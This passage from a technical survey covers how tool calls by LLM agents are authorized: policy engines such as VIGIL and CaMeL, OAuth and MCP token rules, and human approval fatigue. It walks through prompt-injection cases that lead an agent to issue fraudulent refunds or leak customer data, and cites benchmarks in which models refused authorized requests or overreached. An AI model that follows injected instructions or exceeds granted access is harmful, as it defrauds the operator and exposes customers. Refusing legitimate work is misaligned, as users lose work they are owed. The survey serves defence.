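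VIGIL treats the history as an ordered list. It converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. Its rules then specify which events must come before others, and a variable can tie two events to the same value. For example, the retailer could require a delivery check before each refund:

`prec(issue_refund ∧ order = x, check_delivery ∧ order = x)`

Under this rule, the agent may refund an order only after checking the delivery of that same order. Before each call runs, a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) compares the rule with the recorded events. If they conflict, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the event that broke the rule.

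A rule in VIGIL's language could forbid a refund that follows four others in the same run, by nesting the condition "at some earlier point". That would stop the fifth refund of 450 euros, but it would also stop a fifth refund of 5 euros. The language cannot add up amounts, so the cap in euros still needs a separate counter.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with a language model that evaluated the whole run, and with Progent and AgentSpec, which check each call as the agent proposes it.

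| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Clean runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The runs favor VIGIL because most of their violations depend on the order of events or on values passed between them. In older runs from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, a single call usually reveals the violation, and the four systems scored within about four points of each other. Those runs came from a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence about current models. VIGIL checked recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how many tasks an agent would have completed under it, but it does suggest that VIGIL would interrupt about one clean run in ten.

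*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) takes a related approach and applies its ordering rules while the model is still writing the call. It checks whether the history would still satisfy the rules with the proposed call appended.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies combination rules to tools that may be malicious. It first gathers facts about each tool from its description, a trace of its requests to the operating system, a trial run and its source code. It then uses logical rules to decide whether to admit the tool and, later, whether to allow each use of it. For example, a tool that can reach the network may be acceptable for a weather query but not after the agent has read private files. In 20 test scenarios, the logical rules, a conventional program and a language model all made the right decision every time when given the full policy, though 20 scenarios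 are too few to rank the three methods. Performance fell substantially without the combination rules.

### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

The PCAS rule on sensitive files blocks a message when the agent has read something sensitive, even if the message contains none of it. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tracks individual values instead. According to Zhou and Zhang and to Ji and colleagues, CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan.

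The first model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. For the overnight inbox, the plan might be to read each message, look up the customer it mentions, draft an answer and send it to the sender. The second model reads the emails and drafts the answers, but it can't call tools. The interpreter runs the plan and tracks which values each new value came from, so a draft that uses a customer's record carries the restrictions on that record. Before `send_reply` runs, the interpreter checks the recipient against those restrictions. If only the customer may receive the address, the interpreter blocks the reply to the stranger but would allow the same reply to the customer.

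An email can't add a step to this plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. But the email can still affect the values the plan uses. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the house using an ID in a recent message. CaMeL made the right plan, but text an attacker had added to the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. A policy that refused any ID taken from a message would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's request.

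Restricting the second model to very short answers doesn't remove the problem. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a confidential draft has approval for release. The answer contains almost no information, yet it determines whether the draft leaves the organization. Likewise, if the retailer's plan depends on whether a parcel was lost and the only evidence is the stranger's email, a one-word answer determines whether the retailer pays out 450 euros.

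Data-flow tracking requires the monitor to observe how every value was made, so it can't simply be added to the ordinary loop in which one model reads everything and chooses the next call. It also makes some legitimate work harder. A fixed plan can't easily handle an email that calls for an unforeseen step. Restrictions also accumulate, so a summary of the whole night's messages would carry every customer's restrictions, and perhaps nobody outside the company could receive it. Systems therefore need authorized exceptions, each of which is another policy that somebody has to get right. Declassification releases restricted data under a stated rule, and endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision.

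Later work extends the method. Zhou and Zhang describe Fides, which tracks secrecy and trustworthiness throughout the agent's loop, and multi-CaMeL, which keeps instructions and tool data in separate channels when agents communicate. The LLMbda calculus models the agent formally and provides machine-checked proofs of limits on how changes in protected inputs can affect visible outputs. GAAP keeps a record of earlier disclosures across tasks, which matters if a stranger collects a customer's details one email at a time. Prudentia and APPA are designed to preserve more completed work by planning around the restrictions or recovering after a block. All of these systems depend on accurate labels. If the retailer labels its customer records as public, an interpreter that works correctly will still release them.

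### Permissions narrowed to the task

Another approach is to give the agent fewer permissions at the start. Progent does this with rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. A program checks every call against the rules, and extending them requires approval. For the overnight inbox, the retailer could allow `read_mail`, `read_customer_record` for customers with a message waiting, and `send_reply` only to people who wrote in. The agent would start without `issue_refund` because the employee asked only for answers.

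All ten fraudulent refunds would then fail, but every genuine refund would have to wait for somebody to extend the permissions. The address could still leak, because if the customer and the stranger both wrote in overnight, the agent would be allowed to read the customer's record and reply to the stranger. Progent checks each call's tool and arguments but, as Palumbo and colleagues note, keeps no record of how calls relate to each other. It needs to observe less than PCAS or CaMeL does, and its guarantee is correspondingly narrower.

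Palumbo and colleagues cite a result in which Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 41% to 2%. The result predates the current generation of models, so it is better evidence that the mechanism works than of how much risk remains today. In VIGIL's comparison, Progent flagged 47 of 80 clean runs, all because its list of permitted calls left out something harmless. Li, Chen and colleagues based the policies for that comparison on the skills' documentation, which rarely lists every safe command, so someone who knew the tasks might have written better ones. Narrow permissions cause the most false alarms when nobody can list the legitimate calls in advance.

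Because the permissions a task needs depend on the plan, Zhou and Zhang make the choice of plan part of least privilege. They look for a plan π that is good enough for the goal and satisfies

`A(π) ⊆ G`

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the agent has been granted. To answer emails in a foreign language, for instance, the agent could use translation software on the retailer's own computers or send the emails to an outside service. Removing unused permissions from the second plan would still leave the outside disclosure in place, whereas choosing the first plan avoids it.

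*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a stricter design in which the services behind the tools check that each call belongs to the user's task. Its test set contains 100 tasks and 634 calls that fall outside them, and the services must reject all of these calls. The services have little to check a call against when the task is vague, so the agent should first replace references such as "the person in the last message" with a specific name or account.

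### Who will write the rules

A practical objection is that nobody will write the policies, because the retailer would have to turn its refund rules into Datalog, label every tool, decide who may receive each kind of data, and repeat the work whenever something changed. The PCAS experiment gives some idea of the effort. The airline and shop policies run to hundreds of lines of ordinary language. Palumbo and colleagues wrote the formal rules with help from Claude Code and reviewed them by hand, without attempting to automate the translation.

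A few rules may provide much of the benefit, however. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, tested IBM's CUGA agent on 26 business tasks. It completed 46% of them with no policies, 72% with two and 78% with five. Most of these policies guide the model, for example by warning it about an unreliable service, so they don't offer the guarantees of PCAS. But they were short and written in ordinary language, and the higher completion rate gives businesses a reason to write them.

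The other answer is to have models write the policies. AuthBench tests the hardest version of this, in which a model must infer what access a task needs before the task begins. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models withheld access that the task required and granted access that it didn't. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study with the same finding and concludes that making a model more cautious or more permissive overall can't correct these errors. A more cautious model might correctly leave out `issue_refund`, but also leave out `read_customer_record` when the agent needs it.

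Related experiments suggest how common such errors are. *SudoBench* (2026) gives models pairs of requests, only one of which is authorized, and asks them to act on that one. When nothing in the prompt distinguished the two, models handled 5.8% of pairs correctly. When labels showed where each instruction came from, they handled about half of the prompt-injection pairs correctly. Six of ten models did worse on those pairs with the full authorization context than with the source labels alone. Some refused authorized requests just because the data looked sensitive. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) likewise found that some models explored too widely while others abandoned legitimate work. These models were judging requests rather than writing policies, but a policy writer has to make the same distinctions.

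Translating an existing rule is easier than inferring one. VIGIL has Claude Opus 4.6 convert a skill's written instructions into formal rules, and ordinary software then does all the checking. Some of its false alarms came from translation errors. In one case, the instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single meeting. A person who reads the rule before it takes effect can catch such a mistake, and the retailer needs to review each rule only once, however many calls it covers.

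Fixed limits can also contain a model's mistakes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that grants a permission only if it is within a fixed maximum for the department, a model predicts that the task needs it, and it doesn't create a combination on a forbidden list. An attacker who can alter the task description can make the model predict that the task needs too many permissions, but the model can't raise the department's maximum or take a combination off the forbidden list. The retailer would then have to write only the maximums and the list by hand, which is more realistic than writing a complete policy for every task.

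### What a sandbox adds

Like a simple hook, these monitors can't check what a script does once it is running. VIGIL missed one violation for this reason, when the agent ran `secure_archive.py`. The instructions required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The script wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, but the history showed only that the agent had run a script.

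A sandbox's limits also apply inside scripts. If a sandbox had blocked deletions in that folder, the script couldn't have removed the original. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentBound, which confines programs that offer tools through MCP, and ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser agent's requests to websites. *ActPlane* (2026) moves policy rules into the operating system so that they cover indirect actions as well as direct ones. The retailer could use a sandbox to prevent the agent from bypassing the tools, so that the counter and the history rules apply to every refund and lookup.

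The operating system has little information about what an action means. Ravindran and Deochake point out that a trace of system calls may show a network connection without showing whether the program is using a service normally or stealing data. Similarly, a sandbox can't distinguish a large refund from a small one, or a refund for a lost parcel from one based on a false claim. Checking the claim requires the order, the delivery record and the refunds already paid, which the operating system doesn't have. ceLLMate provides somewhat more information by matching web requests to actions such as making a purchase, but recognizing a refund still doesn't establish that the retailer owes it.

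## Whose authority a tool call carries

The API key that the retailer's agent has used so far doesn't identify the employee the agent is working for. A different credential could identify that employee to the payment service and limit the agent to what the employee agreed to.

An agent can act with a user's authority or with its own. If it acts with the support employee's authority, a refund goes through only if that employee could have issued it by hand. If it acts with its own, the retailer gives the agent an account and a set of rights, much as it would for a new employee, and those rights stay the same whoever is using the agent. OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an online service, supports both. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) distinguishes access on behalf of a resource owner, meaning whoever can grant the access, from access that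 a program obtains on its own behalf. The first authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025) give the example of an agent that checks a store's inventory, which it can do as itself because it doesn't need to impersonate anyone.

### OAuth in outline

Without something like OAuth, a program that needs a user's data has to ask for the user's password. It can then do everything the user can, and the user can stop it only by changing the password. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that gives limited access for a limited time. The program that requests access is the client. An authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens, and a resource server checks the tokens and carries out the client's requests. In MCP, the client is part of the agent's host application, and the MCP server is the resource server.

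Suppose the retailer moves `issue_refund` to a remote MCP server. The agent's client calls it without a token, and the server rejects the call and returns the location of its authorization server and, ideally, the access the call needs. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The employee logs in, sees a page that names the program and the access it is requesting, and consents. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret that it created before the employee logged in, so that a stolen code is useless on its own. A client acting on its own behalf gets a token by presenting its own credentials, without the browser or consent steps.

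The scope of a token is the set of actions it permits, written as short labels such as `files:read`. Its audience is the service it is meant for. An access token usually works for anyone who holds it, so if the payment service accepted tokens meant for the mail server, a dishonest operator of the mail server could spend the retailer's money. MCP servers must therefore reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for them.

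Access tokens also expire. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* recommends short lifetimes, so that a leaked token soon stops working. But a client may hold a refresh token, which it can trade for new access tokens without asking the employee again. This lets an agent keep working overnight, but the agent may also still have access after the employee has stopped paying attention to it. A client can end access early by asking the authorization server to revoke a token. Archestra's *MCP OAuth 2.1 Quick Reference* recommends doing this when a user logs out or someone steals the token. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because a resource server that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires.

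### One refund through three services

The client calls `issue_refund` on the MCP server with the employee's token. The server checks that the token is valid, unexpired and meant for it, and that the scope covers refunds. The server then has to call the payment service to move the money, and it needs a credential for that call too.

MCP forbids the server from forwarding the employee's token to the payment service, though doing so would be easy. The server must instead obtain a separate token from the payment service's own authorization server. MCP's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. The payment service's logs may attribute a forwarded request to a source other than the server that sent it. Clients could get around limits that depend on a token's audience, such as rate limits. If the server also forwards tokens without checking them, a thief with a stolen token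 can use the server as a relay.

Token exchange is one way to obtain it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a request in which a service hands in one token and receives another. The subject token identifies the person for whom the service wants the new token, here the employee. An optional actor token identifies the party doing the exchange, here the MCP server. The new token can have the payment service as its audience and a narrower scope than the old one. A `may_act` claim (a labeled statement inside a token) can record in advance who may act for whom, so the authorization server can refuse an exchange by anyone else.

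The new token can take one of two forms, and the choice determines what the payment service can find out about the refund. A delegation token names the employee and, in an `act` claim, the party acting for the employee. An impersonation token names only the employee, and according to Token Protocol Explorer's *Token Exchange Impersonation*, nobody can distinguish it from a token the employee obtained personally.

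| Credential the MCP server presents | Who the payment service can identify | What its log shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP server's own key | The MCP server | A refund by the MCP server, with no employee |
| An impersonation token | The employee | A refund by the employee, as if made by hand |
| A delegation token | The employee and the MCP server | A refund by the MCP server for the employee |

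If the MCP server uses its own key, the payment service treats every call alike, so the server has to enforce any differences in what employees may do. With either kind of exchanged token, the payment service can apply the employee's own refund limit. The simple delegation token still omits the agent's client because it names only the last party to act. An `act` claim can contain earlier actors, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving or checking such a chain.

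Token exchange also requires cooperation between organizations. If an outside company runs the payment service, that company's authorization server has to accept a token from the retailer's. MCP's July 2026 rules list ten standards they build on, and token exchange isn't one of them, so the MCP server's developer has to choose how to get the second token.

All three credentials would allow the 450-euro refund that a stranger's email induced the model to request. The delegation token would contain the fullest record of the refund, but that record would still be misleading because it would show the server acting for the employee. That is true of the session, but the employee never asked for a refund.

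### What a scope cannot express

The employee wanted the agent to answer the overnight messages. Suppose the consent page offered a scope called `payments`, which covers charging cards, refunding customers and paying suppliers. Answering the messages might require a few refunds but no charges or supplier payments, yet the agent's token would allow all three until it expired.

The retailer could split the scope and request only `refunds`. That would rule out supplier payments but still allow any refund to any customer. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published by the IETF, which maintains OAuth, says that scopes suit coarse requests but can't express one such as "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". The scope `refunds` is a label with no place for an order number, an amount or a payee.

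The IETF's document defines a more detailed request that can carry that information. This suits a shopper who is about to pay a known sum to a known merchant, but it suits the overnight inbox less well, because nobody knows at nine in the morning which refunds the messages will justify. The employee would have to consent again for each refund, or the authorization server would have to look up the orders and decide whether to allow each one, which is the job of the policy engines described earlier.

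MCP's rules can give an agent more access than it needs. A client should request the scopes that the server names for the call or, if the server names none, every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol (2025) justifies this by noting that a general-purpose client usually doesn't know enough about a service to choose, so the choice is left to the authorization server and the user. The published list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but if the operator lists every scope, a client that follows this rule will request them all.

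A token's scope also tends to grow. When a call needs more than the token permits, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes, and the client asks for a new token. This is step-up authorization. The July 2026 rules tell the client to request

`new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes the server now requires`

so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. A server may work out the required scopes from the arguments of a call, so the retailer could demand a scope called `refunds:large` for anything over 100 euros. The employee would then have to consent before the agent could pay a genuine refund of 300 euros. But the new token would include `refunds:large` for as long as it lasted. If the stranger's refund of 450 euros came up ten minutes later, the token would already cover it, and nobody would ask the employee again. Short lifetimes help only if the authorization server also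 drops the extra scope when it renews the token.

*MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), by Tigera, which sells security software for agents, compares a scope such as `mcp:tools` to a building key, which doesn't determine what its holder may do inside. The comparison fits how most services use scopes. OAuth can keep an agent without a `refunds` scope away from refunds altogether, but controlling what an agent with that scope may do requires checks on individual calls.

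### How MCP's authorization rules developed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, had no authorization rules. Its maintainers were considering ways to add them, and it let clients and servers agree on their own methods (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

The March 2025 version introduced a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth. Developers who supported authorization had to follow OAuth 2.1, protect authorization codes with a client secret of the kind described above, and run all authorization endpoints over encrypted connections. This put a heavy load on MCP servers, because they could also act as the authorization server. If a server relied on an outside login service, it had to obtain that service's token, issue its own, and keep the two synchronized. Clients that found no published description of a server guessed the endpoint addresses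 by replacing the path in the server's URL with `/authorize` or `/token`.

In June 2025 the maintainers separated the two roles. According to Parecki (2025), an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in, and a dedicated authorization server did both. A company could therefore use the login system it already had. Each MCP server that supported authorization now had to publish the location of its authorization server.

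The June version also required clients to name the server where they would use a token each time they requested one. According to the Model Context Protocol, this is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Otherwise, a malicious server could direct a client to a legitimate authorization server and collect a token that other services would accept. If the token names the malicious server as its audience, legitimate services will reject it. This works only if the authorization server supports the feature, but clients must send the name either way.

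The November 2025 version let servers state which scopes a call required, so that clients could start with few and request more as needed. It also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves. MCP clients connect to servers they have not used before, and until then they had mostly registered on the spot through dynamic client registration. Under the new method, a client's identifier is a web address where the authorization server finds a document listing the client's name and the addresses to which the server may send authorization codes.

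New rules reach working systems slowly. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (January 2026) described the June 2025 version of the rules as more widely implemented than its successor. The 28 July 2026 revision was still current in late November.

Authorization has been optional in every version of MCP that has had rules for it, including the current one. In the July 2026 text, authorization "is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", and servers reached over HTTP *should* follow the rules if they support it. The many requirements marked "must" apply only to developers who have chosen to support authorization. A server that accepts calls from anyone, without a token, can therefore conform to MCP.

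### The six refinements of July 2026

OAuth developed in settings where many applications relied on one authorization server. Tigera points out that MCP reverses this, because one client deals with many servers, and each may have a different authorization server that the client discovers at runtime. A client that uses a dozen authorization servers can confuse one with another, and two of the six refinements address that problem.

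The first defends against the mix-up attack. Suppose the employee's client uses both the retailer's authorization server and one that an attacker controls. The client starts a login with the attacker's server, which redirects the employee's browser to the retailer's. The employee sees a familiar page and agrees. The retailer's server returns an authorization code to the client, but the client has recorded this login as one with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed that each response identify the authorization server that issued it. The client records the intended server before the login and must discard the code if the response names a different one.

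The protection is incomplete for now, because authorization servers *should* send the identifier but don't have to. When a response lacks the identifier, the client rejects it if the server has announced that it sends one, and otherwise goes ahead. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), a later version is expected to reject all responses without the identifier.

The second refinement ties a client's registration to the authorization server that issued it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must store its credentials separately for each authorization server, never present them to another, and register again if a service moves to a new one. Some clients had previously presented an old identifier to a new server, which sometimes worked, according to Tigera.

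The other four refinements mostly make existing procedures more reliable:

- Clients that register dynamically must declare whether they are web or native applications. Authorization servers often assumed the former and then refused desktop programs, which receive their codes at an address on the user's own machine.
- The rules now explain how a client requests refresh tokens from authorization servers that follow OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.
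- They make the client responsible for carrying earlier scopes forward during step-up authorization, as in the `refunds:large` example.
- They clarify the standard web address at which a client looks for an authorization server's description.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* acknowledges that none of this is new to OAuth. The refinements make it harder to send a code or credential to the wrong server. They do not address whether the agent should make a given refund once the right server has issued the right token.

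The July revision also deprecated dynamic client registration in favor of web addresses as client identifiers. The older procedure still works, and under the maintainers' new policy it will remain for at least twelve months.

### The flaw in OAuth proxies

Dynamic registration also contributed to a flaw that the maintainers have documented since June 2025. Many MCP servers are proxies that offer someone else's service to agents. Suppose a proxy offers the payment company's service. The payment company recognizes the proxy as a single client with one fixed identifier, but any number of agent applications may register with the proxy.

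The employee uses the proxy through a legitimate application and consents on the payment company's page. The payment company stores a cookie in the employee's browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker then registers an application with the proxy and gets the employee to click a link that starts a login for that application. The payment company recognizes the proxy's identifier and the cookie, and skips the consent page. The proxy receives the approval and issues a code to the attacker's application, which lets the attacker use the payment service as the employee.

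Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy uses a permission it obtained for one party on behalf of another. The payment company can't detect this because it can't tell apart the applications behind the proxy. The employee consented only to one particular application's use of the proxy.

To prevent the flaw, the proxy must obtain the user's consent for each client application separately, before sending the user on to the outside service. Its consent page must name the application, list the access it wants, and show the address that will receive the code. The proxy must record the approval against that application's identifier, since recording only that the user has consented would recreate the flaw. It must send codes only to the exact address the application registered.

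An employee can still approve a malicious application with a reassuring name. Showing the address that will receive the authorization code lets a careful employee check where it is going. This helps less with desktop applications, because they all receive their codes on the user's own machine, and the maintainers recommend that authorization servers display an extra warning for them.

### An identity for the agent or a token for the user

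Even when all these rules work, the token identifies the client and usually the user, but not the agent. This is Tigera's main criticism. If 200 agents run inside one host application, they share one client identity, so an investigator can find out which application misused a token but not which agent. Under the July rules, a client should state its name and version with every request, but the client reports these itself. Tigera wants the platform on which an agent runs to issue the agent's identity, so that the agent can't misreport it. Tigera sells a product that does this, but its criticism is consistent with MCP's rules, which define roles for clients, MCP servers and authorization servers but not for agents.

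If the customer-service agent has a separate identity, the retailer can set its refund limit at 100 euros, whatever the employee's own limit is, and can shut down a faulty agent without locking out the staff. The retailer also needs a separate identity for an agent that starts on a schedule at three in the morning, when no employee is there to consent and the agent is not properly acting on anyone's personal authority.

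The weakness appears when several people use the same agent. The agent needs enough rights for the most senior of them, so a trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds can ask the agent for one, and the payment service will identify only the agent, which is allowed to pay. The agent is then a confused deputy, even without an attacker. Surapani and colleagues note that an operator may expose tools that a given user has no right to use, as in the trainee's case.

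An on-behalf-of token, which the agent holds for a particular user, prevents this because the payment service can refuse the trainee's refund. It also ties the refund to a person. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

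But the employee's authority is usually wider than the task, and an agent with an impersonation token gets all the authority that the token's scope covers. If the agent pays the stranger, the log shows a refund by the employee, who then has to prove that a model chose it. The employee may also have barely consented. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that the Model Context Protocol now lists as stable, a company's identity provider connects employees to approved MCP servers when they first log in, without separate approval for each application. That makes sense for the retailer, because the money is its own, but "on behalf of the employee" then reflects a login and a company policy more than a decision by the employee.

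The two approaches are compatible, and a delegation token that names both the employee and the agent combines them. The payment service can then require that each of them has the right to make the refund:

`permitted = employee's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ token's scope`

If the employee may refund up to 500 euros and the agent up to 100, the system refuses the stranger's 450-euro refund. The trainee has no right to issue refunds, so the agent cannot issue one for the trainee either. This design seems better for work that a person starts, and it leaves the agent's own identity for scheduled work. It is harder to build than either approach alone. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across token types.

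A fraudulent refund of 90 euros would still pass, and the log would correctly record the employee, the agent and the MCP server, but not the email that led the model to write the call. Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorization decision needs both a record of who passed authority to whom and a separate record of where information came from. Tokens carry only the record of authority. To learn that a stranger's message prompted the refund, the retailer needs a session history like the one PCAS keeps.

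## Human approval of tool calls

Neither a token nor a policy engine can establish whether the retailer owes a particular refund, so many systems leave that decision to a person. The framework holds the call, shows it to someone and runs it only if they approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports such approval steps in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined, based on their documentation.

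### What one click authorizes

Suppose the model proposes a 15-euro refund for a broken mug, and the employee checks the order and wants to approve it. The narrowest approval covers only that call with those arguments. Codex users can also approve a type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *running codex safely*. Claude Code and several other products also offer an "always allow" option that lasts into later sessions.

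| What the employee approves | What then runs without another question | Most the agent could pay out |
|---|---|---|
| This call | The refund for the mug | 15 euros |
| `issue_refund` for this session | Any refund until the session ends that day | 2,000 euros |
| `issue_refund` in every session | Any refund on any day | 2,000 euros a day, or 500,000 over 250 working days |

The sums depend on the retailer enforcing the daily cap of 2,000 euros described earlier. The stranger's 450-euro refund would trigger a new approval request under the first approval and be issued without one under the other two.

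The gap arises because the wider approvals are tied to a tool's name. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email tool, for which "always allow" covers every later recipient and attachment. Limiting the approval to one project folder changes little, because the folder determines when the rule applies, not what the tool can reach. The paper's system, ConLeash, describes each call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects it has. The user approves a boundary based on these properties, and ConLeash asks again only when a call crosses it. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of 291 crossings. In a study with 16 people, participants granted lasting permissions with a boundary 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in an ordinary interface. The retailer would want a boundary such as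 "refunds up to 20 euros", but ConLeash's four properties don't include an amount.

### Conditions for a meaningful approval

A person who approves a tool call has made a decision about it only if they see what will actually run, have the time and knowledge to judge it, and can rely on the call not changing afterwards.

Even the exact call may not show an approver enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. Some steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

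Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
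| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but reviewers took twice as long and refused a few more good requests. The difference between the last two screens is too uncertain to establish that the arrangement itself mattered. Conditions favored the reviewers, who had only 12 requests to judge, half of them harmful. They still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests on the best screen.

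Some requests don't contain enough information for a person to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Likewise, an employee can't tell from "Refund 450 euros, reason: lost parcel" whether a parcel was lost. For the employee to check, the framework would have to fetch the order and the delivery record and display them next to the request.

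To keep the call from changing after approval, the framework can tie the approval to a digest of the tool name and arguments the person reviewed. A digest is a short value computed from text that changes if the text does. Just before running the call, the framework computes the digest again and, if it differs, asks the person again. If a command runs a script, the digest must also cover the script's contents, because the agent could otherwise rewrite the file after the approval without changing the command.

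### When the tool itself changes

An approval that outlasts one call also depends on the tool staying the same. An MCP server can supply a different definition of the same tool tomorrow. No central authority verifies that these definitions fully describe the tools' effects, as Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

Suppose that in March the retailer approves `send_reply`, a tool from an outside supplier, for every session. In June an attacker takes over the supplier's account and adds a sentence to the tool's description, instructing the model to include the customer's full record in each message. If the host stored the approval under the name `send_reply`, it won't prompt for approval again, and the model will read the new sentence as part of the tool's instructions.

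Pinning ties an approval to one version of a tool. When an employee approves the tool, the host saves a digest of its name, description and argument schema. If any of these differ in a later `tools/list` response, the approval lapses and the host shows the employee what changed.

That catches a new description, but the intruder could leave the definition alone and change only the code, so that the server copies every message to another address. For a local server, the retailer can also pin the software by installing one exact version and verifying a digest of its files, including the libraries it uses. The retailer can't do this for a remote server, because the supplier runs the code and the retailer can't tell which version answered. It then has to rely on limiting what the server's credentials permit. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody has reviewed them.

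### Evidence of approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%. Careful review could also produce such rates, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is more informative because it suggests that they do reject requests that cover a whole piece of work.

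Anthropic also commissioned a direct test from a research vendor. The vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the result may understate how careful people are with their own systems. Anthropic also had a product to promote and published the result to justify replacing manual approval. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be several times higher for manual review to look dependable.

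Surveys by university researchers had similar results, though they rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to actions. Approving without close review was more common among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

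Yan studied people outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks. When the assistant asked about every action, participants approved these seven 40% of the time. Some of these approvals are reasonable, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. But about a third also let it read their bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet.

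A second group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions. The rules therefore blocked fewer of these actions than asking about everything did. Participants may have felt they had already taken precautions, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

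Fatigue also leads users to loosen their permission settings. Wang and colleagues argue that even restrictive configurations become more permissive over time, because each "always allow" widens what the agent may do and few products offer a way to narrow it again. They relied on documentation and incident reports and did not observe users, but Anthropic's later usage data support their argument. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. A framework that offers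 to make frequent approvals permanent therefore risks creating lasting permissions from approvals that users gave without paying attention.

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows why small error rates matter. Suppose a company's staff answer 20,000 requests a year, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the staff stop half of the harmful ones:

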